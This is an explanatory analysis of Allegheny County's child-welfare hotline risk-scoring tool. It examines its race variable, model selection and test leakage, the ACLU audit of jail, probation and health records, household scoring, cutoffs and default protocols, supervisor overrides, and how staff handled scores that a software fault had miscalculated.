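| Black children as a share of the low group | 15.0% | 19.3% |
| Ratio of the two shares | 3.76 | 2.66 |
| Placement rate in the top group, relative to the low group | 14.05 | 12.28 |
| Share of deaths and near-deaths in the top group | 49% | 49% |

The figures 3.76 and 2.66 compare the racial makeup of the top and low groups. The developers' text wrongly describes them as how many times more likely a Black child was to fall in the top group than in the low one.

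Including race made the tool slightly better at distinguishing children who were placed outside the home from those who were not, but it identified no more of the deaths and near-deaths that mattered most to county leaders. The developers recommended leaving race out, describing the choice as a trade-off between concerns about bias and a small loss of precision. The county later explained that race does not improve accuracy, which leaves out the small improvement the developers found.

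The effect on who gets flagged was modest. The top group contained 24 percent of referrals. If its size stayed the same as the Black share fell from 56.3 to 51.4 percent, then out of every 1,000 referrals, about 12 involving Black children left the group and a similar number involving other children entered it. More children may have changed places within each racial group, but that wouldn't affect these percentages.

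Removing race from the model left most of the racial difference in place. Black children made up 37 percent of the sample and 51 percent of the top group. The developers expected this because other predictors, such as criminal-justice history, are strongly correlated with race, possibly as a result of institutional bias. In the scores that screeners saw up to the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children scored between 15 and 20, compared with 39 percent of white children.

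### Regression or random forest

Version 1 used a plain regression. The 2017 report calls it a probit model and later documents call it logistic, but the two usually rank people almost identically. In January 2017, five months after the launch, the developers tested a random forest, which averages the estimates of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random selection of records and variables, and sorts families by a series of questions, such as whether a parent has been in jail in the past year. A random forest can detect combinations of facts that a regression misses, but it is hard to explain why one family scored higher than another.

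The forest seemed far more accurate, with an AUC of 88 percent for placement against 77 percent for the regression. When each model was set to flag the riskiest quarter of the records, the forest flagged 77 percent of the children who were later placed and the regression flagged 58 percent. Both models flagged 54 percent of the placed children, only the forest flagged 24 percent, only the regression flagged 5 percent, and neither flagged 17 percent. The flag therefore depended on the type of model for 29 percent of the placed children. Since about 13 percent of screened-in children were placed, that is roughly four in every 100 screened-in records, not counting children who were flagged but never placed. The developers recommended showing screeners a warning from the forest in addition to the regression score.

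Much of the random forest's lead came from a mistake in the test. Developers usually test a model on records they held back when building it. For Version 1, they held back a random 30 percent of the records. Each record covered one child in one referral, so one sibling's record could be used to build the model and another's, from the same referral, to test it.

Suppose the girl and her brother both later entered foster care, and her record is in the training set while his is in the test set. The two records share the mother's jail dates, the neighborhood's poverty rate and the number of children at home, a combination that few other families have. A flexible model can in effect memorize that this combination ended in placement. It then gives the brother a high score, which counts as a successful prediction in the test, even though the model couldn't use what it memorized to score a new family.

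Chouldechova and colleagues disclosed the problem and a similar one. The developers had chosen the 71 placement variables using all the records, including those they later used for the test. The paper also states that the same child could appear in both the training and test data through different referrals, whereas the Version 2 report says only siblings could. Neither error changed the scores that screeners were seeing.

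With the split corrected, the forest's advantage nearly disappeared:

| AUC for placement | January 2017 test (Allegheny County DHS) | Corrected test (Chouldechova and colleagues) | Version 2 test (Vaithianathan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with Version 1's selection method | 77% | 74% | |
| Logistic regression without selection | | 70% | 64% |
| Random forest | 88% | 77% | 76.3% |
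| XGBoost | | 80% | 75.8% |
| LASSO | | | 76.0% |

XGBoost also uses decision trees, but builds them in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The January and corrected tests each used 46,503 screened-in records. In the corrected test, the forest did eleven points worse and the regression three points worse, as expected if the more flexible model had memorized more. Among the riskiest quarter, the forest's lead in identifying later placements shrank from 19 percentage points to 4.

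The corrected test also suggests that the county may be understating the accuracy of Version 1. The county now reports 70 percent and cites Chouldechova and colleagues, but their 70 percent figure is for a regression on all the variables. Their copy of the deployed model reached 74 percent. LASSO therefore improved on Version 1 by only about two points, not the twelve that separate it from the plain regression in the Version 2 test.

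For Version 2, the developers kept all the children in a referral on the same side of the split between training and test data. LASSO, the random forest and XGBoost scored within half a point of one another. The random forest flagged as high-risk 56.6 percent of the referrals that led to a placement, compared with 53.7 percent for LASSO, but it also flagged more referrals overall, 25.1 percent compared with 23.8 percent. Under either model, 47.6 percent of the flagged referrals led to a placement.

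The developers chose LASSO mainly for practical reasons. A LASSO model is a list of weights that the county can install and check, while errors in a system of linked trees are hard to trace. Tracing errors mattered because the tool combines several databases whose contents change, as the benefits and diagnosis records had shown. LASSO also treated racial groups most alike on one measure. Black children with the high-risk flag were 3.1 times as likely to be placed as Black children without it, and the ratio for other children was 3.2. The forest's ratios were 2.7 and 3.3.

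Equally accurate models can lead to investigations of different families. Vaithianathan and colleagues note that the models give high scores to different families, but they do not report how many. The rates at which LASSO and the forest caught placements are consistent with either almost complete overlap or very little. The January 2017 comparison is the only direct count, and it probably exaggerates the difference, because the forest had likely memorized, through their siblings, some of the children that only it flagged.

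Using a weighted model instead of a simple rule made a clearer difference than choosing among the better models. The developers compared Version 1 with rules that screeners could apply by hand. One rule flagged every referral in which someone had been reported at least twice in the past year. It covered 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children in them were later placed. Among children in the 21 percent of referrals that the model ranked highest, 27 percent were placed. The mistakes that inflated the early AUCs may also have inflated the model's result here, but they are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

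### What happens without the jail, probation and health records

If several models are about equally accurate, the county can choose among them on other grounds, including which records it is willing to use. The ACLU tested how much accuracy the county would lose by doing so. It worked with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit that says its analyses have been used by truth commissions and international criminal tribunals. The county gave the auditors the weights of several versions of the tool, three months of actual scores from early 2021, and nearly the same records from 2010 to 2014 that the developers had used for Version 2.

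The auditors retrained the model using the developers' procedure, leaving out one group of variables at a time. The full model had an AUC of 73.9 percent on their data. The AUC fell to 73.7 percent when they removed juvenile probation records, and to the same figure when they instead removed all the variables that record whether a person was "ever in" a given system. Removing behavioral-health records made a similarly small difference, and removing all three groups together lowered the AUC by less than one percentage point.

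The county has stated that every factor in the model has significant predictive power. That can be true even of a variable that adds almost nothing once the model has the others, because the variable can still have a reliable statistical link to placement. *Better Together?* tested, in an experiment, a tool that scores families from past child-welfare records alone. When workers had access to the tool, fewer children later went to the hospital with conditions associated with maltreatment, but the experiment did not test whether more data would have helped further.

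The records that add so little accuracy are distributed very unevenly. The ACLU counted how many referred households had at least one member with a permanent mark of each kind. It classed a household as Black if the data recorded anyone in the referral as Black:

| At least one person was ever | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| On juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| In the county jail | 65% | 40% |
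| In the public-benefits data | 97% | 80% |

The benefits figures are a better guide to the county's records than to Version 2, because that version's published list of variables includes none from the benefits files. Every version included jail and probation data.

Removing the probation records would have changed how some families were treated. Among households with a probation record, the share labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. The ACLU's percentages imply that about one household in six had such a record, and most of these had the high-risk label, so roughly one or two referrals in every 100 would have lost the label. Because the score is a rank, other families would have moved up, and some may have gained the label.

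The removal of permanent marks did much less to narrow the racial gap. Among referrals that named five or more people, the model with these variables recommended an investigation for 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without them, the gap was 15.6 points. The audit makes a good case that the county could give up these records at almost no cost in accuracy. It also suggests that doing so would leave most of the disparity in place, since the remaining variables carry much of the same information. (The ACLU traces another part of the gap to the use of one score for the whole household.)

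### Permanent marks and disability

Apart from their concern about race, the auditors also objected that the "ever in" variables cast "permanent suspicion" on a family. If a parent once spent a night in the county jail, the model keeps counting it whatever the parent does later, even if there was no conviction and the charge had nothing to do with a child. Under Pennsylvania law, by contrast, an unfounded report of child abuse is removed from the county's system in less than a year and a half.

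Version 2 also counts recent months in jail and recent referrals, and these counts do fall with time. Some screeners complained that Version 1 could not take into account the progress of a family that was improving with the help of services.

The concern about disability comes from the behavioral-health records. Version 1 counted events related to substance use and to what it called neurotic disorders, and some of the conditions in the county's data have been considered disabilities under the Americans with Disabilities Act. Version 1 also used Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit that many disabled people receive. The model in use in July 2021 still included three health variables: whether the child had any history of behavioral-health services, whether the alleged perpetrator had one, and how many days had passed since a parent last used them.

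To measure the effect of one of these variables, the ACLU looked for pairs of people in the data who were identical on everything the model used except the alleged perpetrator's history. Those with the history scored between zero and three points higher. Suppose the mother who drinks is the alleged perpetrator and once attended a public clinic, and this accounts for three of the 18 points in her son's score. If she had paid for private treatment, or had never sought any, he would have scored 15, and staff would have seen that number without a default to investigate.

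The Associated Press reported on these findings and, as HRDAG recounts, on the worry at the ACLU and the Department of Justice that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. HRDAG's account also mentions the removal of these parents' children to foster care. The audit measured scores, so it does not test whether the tool led to removals. A record of behavioral-health services also does not correspond closely to disability, because many people who have used such services are not disabled, and the records miss parents with physical disabilities or private doctors. The matched pairs do show that a parent's use of public mental health or addiction services can by itself raise a child's score.

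The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 but had received none when it published. The closest the county had come to answering was in April 2019, when it wrote that receiving a service does not in itself raise or lower a score, and that the effect depends on who received the service, what kind it was, how intensive it was, how long it lasted and how recent it was. That description was reasonable for Version 1 but fits Version 2 poorly, because the health variables that were kept after the diagnosis codes changed no longer distinguish one kind of service from another, or a single appointment from years of treatment.

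## How does a predicted probability become a default to investigate?

The few points that a parent's use of public mental health or addiction services can add to a score matter most if they carry the household up to 18. At that level, the software preselects an investigation, and a supervisor who wants to close the report has to explain why in writing. Four steps lead from the model's estimates to that default:

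1. The model estimates each child's probability of placement within two years.
2. The software turns each probability into a rank from 1 to 20 by comparing it with estimates for children reported between 2010 and 2014.
3. It keeps the highest rank on the referral and drops the others.
4. If that rank and the children's ages meet certain conditions, it shows a label instead of the number and sets a default.

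Only the first step needs a statistical model. The other three are rules that the county can change without changing the model, as it did in October 2019.

### From a probability to a rank

The developers of Version 1 showed screeners a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability itself or a few broad categories. Chouldechova and colleagues later called this "not a principled decision" and said they were reconsidering it, but Version 2 kept the scale.

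Each score covers the same number of past records, but some scores cover a wider range of risk than others. Most reported children have low estimates that lie close together, while the few high estimates are spread widely. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that two cases scoring 19 can differ more in risk than a case scoring 6 and a case scoring 10. For example, two children with estimates of 30 and 40 percent might both score 19, while two with estimates of 4 and 7 percent might score 6 and 10.

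Chouldechova and colleagues tested a copy of Version 1 on children whom staff had investigated. Among those with a score of 20, about 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the white children entered foster care within two years. A score of 20 therefore does not mean that removal is 95 percent likely, or even more likely than not. Allegheny County DHS's 2017 report also covers children whom staff had screened out. Of the riskiest 7 percent, 36 percent entered foster care, compared with 2 percent of roughly the lowest quarter. The score separates these two groups well, although most children in the riskiest group stayed at home.

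White children who scored 20 had about the same placement rate as Black children who scored 18. A single cutoff of 18 therefore includes some white children whose observed risk of placement is lower than that of Black children with the same score.

Because the reference data are fixed, the share of families with high scores can also drift, and the number of defaults can rise without anyone deciding that it should. Using scores from the later model for both periods, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince calculated that the share of children in GPS referrals who fell under the high-risk protocol rose from 22.0 percent in the nineteen months before the tool to 25.4 percent in the year from late October 2019. Among children in CPS referrals, it rose from 19.1 to 25.0 percent. The reported families may have become riskier, or the pandemic may have changed which families people reported. Their files may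 also have grown longer, because in January 2015 the county began keeping referral information that it had previously erased when the state did.

### One score for the whole household

Taking the highest score makes high scores more common among households than among children. A score of 18 or more covers the top three of the twenty groups, or 15 percent of the children's records. The development data contained about two children per referral. If their scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of two children scored 18 or more would be

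1 − 0.85² = 28 percent.

Siblings share parents and much of their history, so their scores tend to be similar and the true share is lower. Allegheny County DHS put the share at 24 percent of referrals for Version 1. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the same group as the riskiest 15 percent of calls, but the 15 percent figure fits children's scores rather than calls.

The county had good reasons to score every child. Its staff must assess all the minors named in a referral, and they told the developers that the choice of whom to record as the victim was somewhat arbitrary. A parent's addiction or a family's homelessness affects every child in the home, but staff do not consistently list them all as victims. If the tool scored only alleged victims, a family's score could depend on which children the screener listed. The teacher called about the eight-year-old because the girl is her pupil,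 but the fourteen-year-old lives with the same mother. A screener who listed only the girl as a victim would get a score of 8, and one who listed both children would get 18.

Siblings' outcomes are also highly correlated, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, so one child's high risk is evidence about the others' risk. These arguments support looking at all the children, but they do not determine how to combine the scores. The county could have shown every child's score.

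The ACLU illustrates the alternatives with a hypothetical family of three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The youngest is the alleged victim.

| Display rule | What staff would see | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Every child's own score | 5, 10 and 18 | None |
| The alleged victim's score | 5 | None |
| The highest score | 18 | None |
| The household protocol | A high-risk label without a number | Investigate |

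A screener who sees only the label knows that somebody in the home scored 18 or more. Three separate scores would show that the child in the allegation has a low score and that the concern comes from the oldest child's record. The label also doesn't show whether the score was 18 or 20, though one point can represent the largest difference in risk at that end of the scale.

The high-risk protocol requires at least one child on the referral to score 18 or higher and at least one to be 16 or younger, but these can be different children. For example, a referral meets both conditions if it includes a 17-year-old with a score of 18 and an 8-year-old sister with a score of 4.

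The ACLU then applied the display rules to the county's past referrals. When each child kept an individual score, every score covered about 5 percent of the children, and similar proportions of Black and non-Black families received each score, except 1 and 20. When each household received a single score, scores rose for everyone, but more for Black households. Black households were more likely than others to score above 10, and the difference was especially large at 20. Under this household protocol, 33 percent of Black households received the high-risk label, compared with 20 percent of non-Black households.

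Taking a maximum can widen a gap even if it treats every family alike. Imagine that 18 percent of the children in one group and 12 percent in another score 18 or more, a difference of six points. If every household has two children with unrelated scores, 33 percent of households in the first group and 23 percent in the second have at least one such child, and the difference has grown to ten points. (The ratio between the groups stays almost the same.)

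The ACLU counted a household as Black if it included at least one Black person, which could have exaggerated the gap. A referral naming more people had more chances both to meet that definition and to contain a high score. The auditors therefore compared households with the same number of children. Black households still had higher scores on average, so household size does not explain the difference. The audit shows how the rules distribute labels, but whether the gap in actual investigations grew or shrank after 2016 also depended on what staff did with those labels.

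The same choice affects how accurate the tool appears. The developers reported accuracy mostly for individual children and used those results to choose LASSO, but screeners see one score or label per household. The ACLU recalculated the tool's performance under six combinations of display rule and outcome. The outcome was a removal of either the individual child or any child on the referral. The tool often did best with individual scores and individual outcomes, which was the developers' method. With measures closer to actual use, the ACLU sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and larger racial differences. Accuracy for individual children is therefore only a rough guide to how well the household label works.

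### Why the cutoff is 18

The developers chose Version 1's cutoff to capture as many deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment as possible. Of 123 such cases, 60 (49 percent) fell in the "mandatory screen-in" group:

| Version 1 group | Share of all referrals | Deaths and near-deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 7 |
| Medium | 28% | 19 |
| High | 27% | 37 |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 60 |

An uninformative score would have placed about 30 of the 123 in the top group. The score placed twice as many there, but it did not predict most of these incidents in advance. The developers included children whose death or injury happened before or at the time of the referral, and an earlier incident may have left records that raised the score. Only 18 referrals came more than 50 days before the incident. The developers said they used the cases as a marker of high-risk families, not to suggest that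 an investigation would have prevented the deaths or injuries.

The aim of capturing as many cases as possible cannot alone explain a cutoff of 18, because a cutoff of 1 would capture all 123. Someone also had to decide how many families the default should cover. If it had included the high group, it would have captured 97 of the 123 cases, or 79 percent, but it would have applied to 51 percent of referrals, slightly more than staff were investigating in total. In explaining the cutoff, the developers do not say how they weighed the extra cases against the extra investigations. Elsewhere in the same report, they argue that, other things equal, society should want fewer investigations because an investigation can harm a family.

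In 2018, Chouldechova and colleagues wrote that the redesigned tool would lower the cutoff to 16, but Version 2 kept it at 18. A cutoff of 16 would have covered the top 25 percent of children's scores. If every referral had two children with unrelated scores, 44 percent of referrals would have included a score of 16 or higher. Siblings' scores are similar, so the real share would probably have been between 25 and 44 percent.

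### What staff had done with these families before

A default to investigate can affect only families that staff would not otherwise have investigated. Its possible effect therefore depends on how staff had treated high-scoring families without it, and the two main sources differ on this. Allegheny County DHS's 2017 report sorted past referrals by Version 1's scores. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince applied a later model to the nineteen months before the tool was introduced and separated families who would have met the later low-risk rule from other low scorers.

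| Risk group | Screened in, 2017 report | Screened in, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol | | 31% |
| Low | 24% | 36% |
| Medium | 36% | 47% |
| High | 49% | 52% |
| Mandatory screen-in or high-risk protocol | 75% | 51% |

According to the 2017 report's figures, staff already followed risk fairly closely, although they screened out 25 percent of the highest-risk group and screened in 24 percent of the low-risk group. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that staff screened out 49 percent of the highest-risk group.

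The county's April 2024 review matches the 2017 report on the investigation rate for the highest-risk group, but its rate for the lowest-risk cases is about twice as high. The two sources cover different years and model versions, and they define "low" differently. The 2017 report's data also included some CPS referrals, which staff had to investigate, and these may have raised its rates. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures are better for estimating what the default could change, because they cover only GPS referrals from the months just before the launch.

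How much the cutoff can influence decisions depends heavily on which figures are used. In the 2017 figures, the default applies to 24 of every 100 referrals, and staff would have closed six of them, so the default could add six investigations per 100 referrals. In Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's figures, which count children, the protocol covers 22 of every 100, and staff would have closed the reports of about 11. Both six and 11 are upper limits because supervisors regularly override the default.

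### "Mandatory" investigations that staff could decline

Version 1 showed screeners a number and a category, plus a "mandatory screen-in" alert if the household's placement score was high enough. Because the number could come from the re-referral model, a household with low placement scores could show a 19 without an alert, while another household showed an 18 with one.

The 2017 report says that call screeners "would be required to accept" flagged referrals for investigation, and its tables label these referrals "Auto". But the same report says that the county wanted a tool to support decisions rather than replace them by, for example, screening children in automatically. In three-hour training sessions before the launch, trainers told staff that the tool did not mandate any response and that they could screen out referrals with high scores.

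The two statements are compatible if the requirement applied only to screeners. A supervisor could close a flagged referral that a screener could not, and the county documented and reviewed each override. "Mandatory" was still a misleading word for an investigation that a supervisor could decline. Version 2 replaced it with "High-Risk Protocol", and Vaithianathan and colleagues describe the defaults as "nudges". Supervisors kept much the same power, and in 2023 the ACLU still described the rule as a mandatory screen-in unless a supervisor overrides it.

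A default can affect decisions even when staff are free to reject it. A supervisor can open or close a report with a score of 17 without a written justification, but needs one to close a report with a score of 18. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the share of referrals that staff screened out under Version 1 fell sharply at 18. Estimated risk rises gradually from one score to the next, so the sudden drop suggests that the alert and the required justification affected decisions beyond the information in the score.

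### How the low-risk rule grew

For its first two years, the tool had a default only for high scores. The county added a low-risk rule with Version 2 and widened it eleven months later:

| In force from | High-risk rule | Low-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2016 | Placement score of 18 or more | None |
| November 29, 2018 | Score of 18 or more and a child aged 16 or younger | Score of 10 or less and all children 12 or older |
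| October 26, 2019 | No change | Score of 12 or less and all children 7 or older |

According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the county introduced the two protocols to standardize most decisions about the highest- and lowest-scoring referrals. It approved the wider low-risk rule in late August 2019. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince give no specific reason for the change. In its 2024 review, the county says only that leadership drove such policy changes, with input from frontline staff and its own analyses. But the new age limit matches that of the county's old rule on field screens, which covered children aged six or younger because most deaths and critical injuries from maltreatment happen at those ages.

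The August 2019 decision also ended a rule that required staff to visit a family, known as a field screen, after a fourth referral within two years if there had been no investigation in that time. Both changes made it easier to close a report without seeing the family.

If the eight-year-old girl is an only child with a score of 8, the wider rule changes what staff would have seen. On October 25, 2019, she was too young for the low-risk protocol, so they would have seen the number and made their own decision. A day later, they would have seen a low-risk label pointing toward closing the report. Her records, the allegation and the model would have been the same. The county had started using a re-estimated model in July, and the October change altered only the rules around it.

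The low-risk label is not the same as the numerical display's "low" category, which covers scores of 1 to 9. A household of teenagers with a score of 12 gets the label even though its score is in the "medium" range (10 to 14), while a household with a six-year-old does not get it even with a score of 2.

The sources are less clear about how strongly the low-risk label pushes staff to close a report. Vaithianathan and colleagues call the label a recommendation, but they also write that the county later added a default like the one for high scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues say staff need no supervisor's approval to screen in a low-risk referral, whereas Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say the referral will be screened out unless a supervisor overrides the default. By April 2024, the county described both the high-risk and low-risk protocols as defaults built into the software.

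The published versions of the high-risk rule also differ by a year in their age limit. Vaithianathan and colleagues apply it to households with a child aged 16 or younger, but the label they reproduce reads "Children Under Age 16", and the county's 2024 review also uses the under-16 limit. A household whose youngest child is 16 would default to investigation under the first version but receive only a numeric score under the second.

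The original low-risk rule covered 4 percent of referrals, so it could have prevented only about one investigation per 100 referrals. Just before the tool's launch, the wider rule would have covered 12.4 percent of children in GPS referrals. Staff had screened in 31 percent of these children, so the rule could have spared at most about four in every 100 children in GPS referrals an investigation. In the year after the change, it covered 8.7 percent, because fewer of the reported families had low scores by then. Another 25.4 percent fell under the high-risk protocol, so about a third of children in GPS referrals were in households for which staff saw a label. For the other two thirds, staff saw a number and had no default to accept or reject.

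## How often do staff overrule the tool, and can they tell when it is wrong?

Only a supervisor can override the default that comes with a high-risk or low-risk label. The more often supervisors do this, the less the default determines who is investigated. How useful their overrides are depends on whether staff can recognize a bad recommendation. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from the first seventeen months of Version 1, when a software fault made the tool display many wrong scores.

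### What an override takes

Suppose the teacher's referral is labeled high-risk because the brother scored 18, but the screener recommends closing it. Investigation is preselected, so to close the referral the supervisor has to change the selection and document the reason. Allegheny County DHS stated in both 2017 and 2019 that it documents and reviews overrides, but did not say who reviews them.

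The default is easier for the supervisor, who has to write a justification for an override but leaves the investigation to somebody else, even though an investigation takes far more work. Overriding a high-risk label also leaves a record that this supervisor closed a report about a family the tool had flagged, which could be uncomfortable if a child is later hurt. In its 2019 list of frequently asked questions, the county responded to the question of whether caseworkers will be afraid to "defy the score" by saying that supervisors have full discretion. Some screeners later told interviewers that they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing, as Allegheny County DHS acknowledged in its 2024 review.

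Another change, to the screeners' job, may have made it easier to disagree with the tool. Before the tool, screeners mainly gathered information for the supervisor. Since its launch, the county has also asked them to recommend a decision, so supervisors who want to override a label may have the screener's recommendation to support them. The county also added a way for staff to report scores that seem wrong or surprising.

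### How often supervisors do it

Chouldechova and colleagues examined 11,157 referrals from the period after the launch and found that supervisors overrode nearly one in four "mandatory screen-ins". Other counts for Version 1 are higher:

| Period | Share of flagged referrals that staff did not investigate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| From August 2016 (11,157 referrals of all kinds) | Nearly 25% | Chouldechova and colleagues |
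| August 2016 to December 2017 | 34% | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |
| First full year | 37% | Allegheny County DHS |
| December 2016 to November 2018 | 39% | Allegheny County DHS |

The lowest figure may be calculated from a different total. Chouldechova and colleagues' charts have separate categories for families with an active case and for pending decisions, and including these referrals in the total would make the share that supervisors overrode look smaller. The 34 percent figure excludes families already under investigation, for whom staff had nothing to decide. A third or more is therefore the better estimate of the override rate for referrals that needed a decision.

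All these rates are for Version 1, which had only the high-risk default. In 2024, Allegheny County DHS wrote that supervisors "regularly" override both the high-risk and low-risk protocols, but gave no rate. Version 2 changed the model, the label and the rules, so its override rate could be higher or lower.

Staff disagreed with low scores too, although under Version 1 this did not count as an override. At every score from 1 to 20, they investigated more than a quarter of referrals. Their decisions followed their own ratings of risk and safety much more closely than they followed the score. Chouldechova and colleagues found no clear association between those ratings and the score. Some disagreement was to be expected because the ratings took into account what the caller had said and Version 1's score did not.

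Chouldechova and colleagues report that override rates also differed between supervisors, so two families with the same alert could be treated differently depending on who was on duty. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cheng and Chouldechova, found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely to screen referrals in, even after accounting for the score.

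The county hoped the tool would make decisions more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared eleven screeners who had handled many referrals both before and after the launch, and found no significant change in consistency. With so few screeners, they could probably have detected only a large change. Allegheny County DHS offered two explanations. Screeners now had more autonomy, and staff disagreed with the tool so often that it had little chance to make their decisions more consistent.

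The developers found the overrides of the highest scores difficult to explain. They suggested that staff sometimes learned important information from the caller that the model lacked. They also pointed to the new statewide hotline, because the county handled its calls differently and had not adapted the tool well to it. Finally, they suggested that the model might be performing worse in daily use than in tests, so that some overrides were justified. The discovery of the software fault later confirmed that the scores had been unreliable, although the fault accounts for few of the overrides.

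### The same quarter before and after

The 2017 methodology report found that, before the tool existed, staff had screened out 25 percent of the referrals it would have flagged. After the launch, supervisors overrode nearly 25 percent of the alerts. The similar rates do not necessarily mean that the default did nothing, nor does the county's figure of 39 percent necessarily mean that the tool made staff less likely to investigate the highest-risk families.

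Neither conclusion follows, because the two groups of families differ. The earlier group comes from the developers' historical data, which included some CPS referrals that staff had to investigate. The 2015 law on mandated reporting then brought in many more referrals, and staff were investigating a declining share of them when the tool was introduced. The later group also contains only families for whom the software displayed an alert. Because of the fault, these were a minority of the families who should have had one.

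De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova made a fairer comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, using the same score and the same exclusions for both periods. They compared referrals from before the launch (January 2015 to July 2016) with referrals from after it (August 2016 to December 2017), leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate and those involving families already under investigation. Among referrals with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share that staff investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, so the share they closed fell from 42 to 29 percent. The increase in investigations began in the month of the launch, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent.

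The same researchers published a longer analysis in 2022, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with somewhat different samples and higher investigation rates throughout. The rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for the highest-scoring group and fell from 61 to 49 percent for everyone else. In both analyses, the top group's rate rose by 12 or 13 percentage points. The researchers also compared 2015 with the months of 2016 before the launch and found similar investigation rates at each score, so an existing trend is unlikely to explain the change.

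### When the screen showed the wrong score

The fault was in the database queries that gave the model facts about each family. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a child with four earlier reports could appear to have none. The county discovered this some time after the launch and has since fixed it.

The researchers recalculated each score from the correct records and compared this "assessed" score with the "shown" score that staff had seen. In the teacher's case, if the query found none of the brother's history, his score would drop from 18 to 9 and the alert would disappear. Some smaller differences arose for ordinary reasons, such as staff later naming a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

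Most errors were small, and only 10 percent of scores were off by more than five points. But only 22 percent were exactly right, and 53 percent were too low. Even a small error matters if it moves a score across the cutoff. The counts in the 2022 analysis show how often that happened:

| | Alert shown | No alert shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for an alert | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
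| Correct score did not | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |

During Version 1's first seventeen months, the software flagged 8.5 percent of referrals, although the county's rule would have flagged 26 percent. About two thirds of the referrals that should have had an alert, which makes investigation the default, did not get one.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. At a hotline, this could mean closing a report because the score is mistakenly low (an error of omission) or investigating because it is mistakenly high (an error of commission). Earlier research has linked automation bias to time pressure and complex tasks, and found less of it among people who are accountable for their decisions. The opposite is algorithm aversion, when people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than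 they are. People are less prone to this aversion if they have some control over the result.

The before-and-after comparison indicates that hotline staff did not ignore the tool, and their decisions when the fault showed them wrong scores suggest that they did not follow it blindly either. If they had, they would have investigated families with the same shown score equally often, whatever the correct score was. Instead, among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the others. When the correct score called for an alert, they investigated about the same share of families whatever score they saw, even if the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low.

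The outcomes of these investigations suggest that staff had good reasons. Among the families investigated in the 11 to 15 range, investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services and 15 percent of the others. Across all investigations, the share that led to services rose from 18 percent before the launch to 21 percent after it, and the share that staff connected to an existing case rose from 19 to 23 percent.

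The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. Staff investigated 66 percent of all referrals with an alert, but 57 percent of those with a mistaken one. In 2020 the researchers took this as a sign that staff were more likely to override an alert when it was wrong. But the later analysis included only 41 mistaken alerts, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

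In 2022 the researchers instead compared referrals that had mistaken alerts with similar referrals that had no alert. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the alert, and investigations of the mistakenly flagged families were less likely to lead to services. We would expect this if the alert itself caused some unnecessary investigations. The difference in odds missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance (the p-value was 0.02, and they required 0.01), and they call the result only a hint of automation bias. The two comparisons are compatible, because staff may trust a mistaken alert less than a correct one and still give it some weight.

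Hotline staff were best at correcting the errors that would have left a child without a visit. Judges in Maryland showed the opposite tendency, according to research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl that both analyses cite. When somebody miscalculated the recommended sentence for a violent offense, judges tended to follow the recommendation if it was too lenient and discount it if it was too harsh.

The researchers also tested whether staff followed the tool more readily for some families than for others. Among referrals that should have had an alert, investigation rates rose for both Black and white children, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighborhood poverty. The 2022 regressions showed no significant difference in adherence by race or poverty. After the launch, staff investigated 58 percent of referrals involving a child from a neighborhood where at least a fifth of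 households were poor, and 57 percent of the rest. If the county had investigated only the highest-scoring referrals, the rates would have been 65 and 54 percent. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) argue in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that workers' judgments also reduce racial disparities.

### Correcting an error without noticing it

Staff could make up for the fault because, besides seeing the score, they had heard from the caller and could open the county's records, which were still correct. In the teacher's case, a screener who looked up the brother would find his earlier reports even though the model had counted none. Many screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they were used to interpreting the records themselves.

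None of this required staff to notice that the tool was broken. A screener who reads the file, forms an opinion and gives the score limited weight will often end up closer to the correct score than to the one shown. Staff saw a score without the facts behind it. The researchers think staff might have discovered the fault if the display had included those facts, but might instead have trusted them and stopped checking the records. The data are good evidence that staff did not simply follow wrong scores, but they do not show that staff could tell which scores were wrong.

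The errors were also not random, and the researchers could predict their size with moderate accuracy from the families' records. This makes sense, because wrongly returning zero distorts the score most when a family has a long history. Families with underestimated scores may therefore have differed from the others in ways that would have worried a screener under any system, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in investigation rates came from staff correcting the score.

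Staff might not do as well today. The researchers ask whether people hired after the launch, who have never worked without a score, would check it against the records in the same way. The display has also changed. Under Version 1, a mistakenly low score only removed a default to investigate. Under the current rules, it could produce a low-risk label and a default to close the report, which the supervisor would have to override to send an investigator. Staff did not face that situation during the study period.

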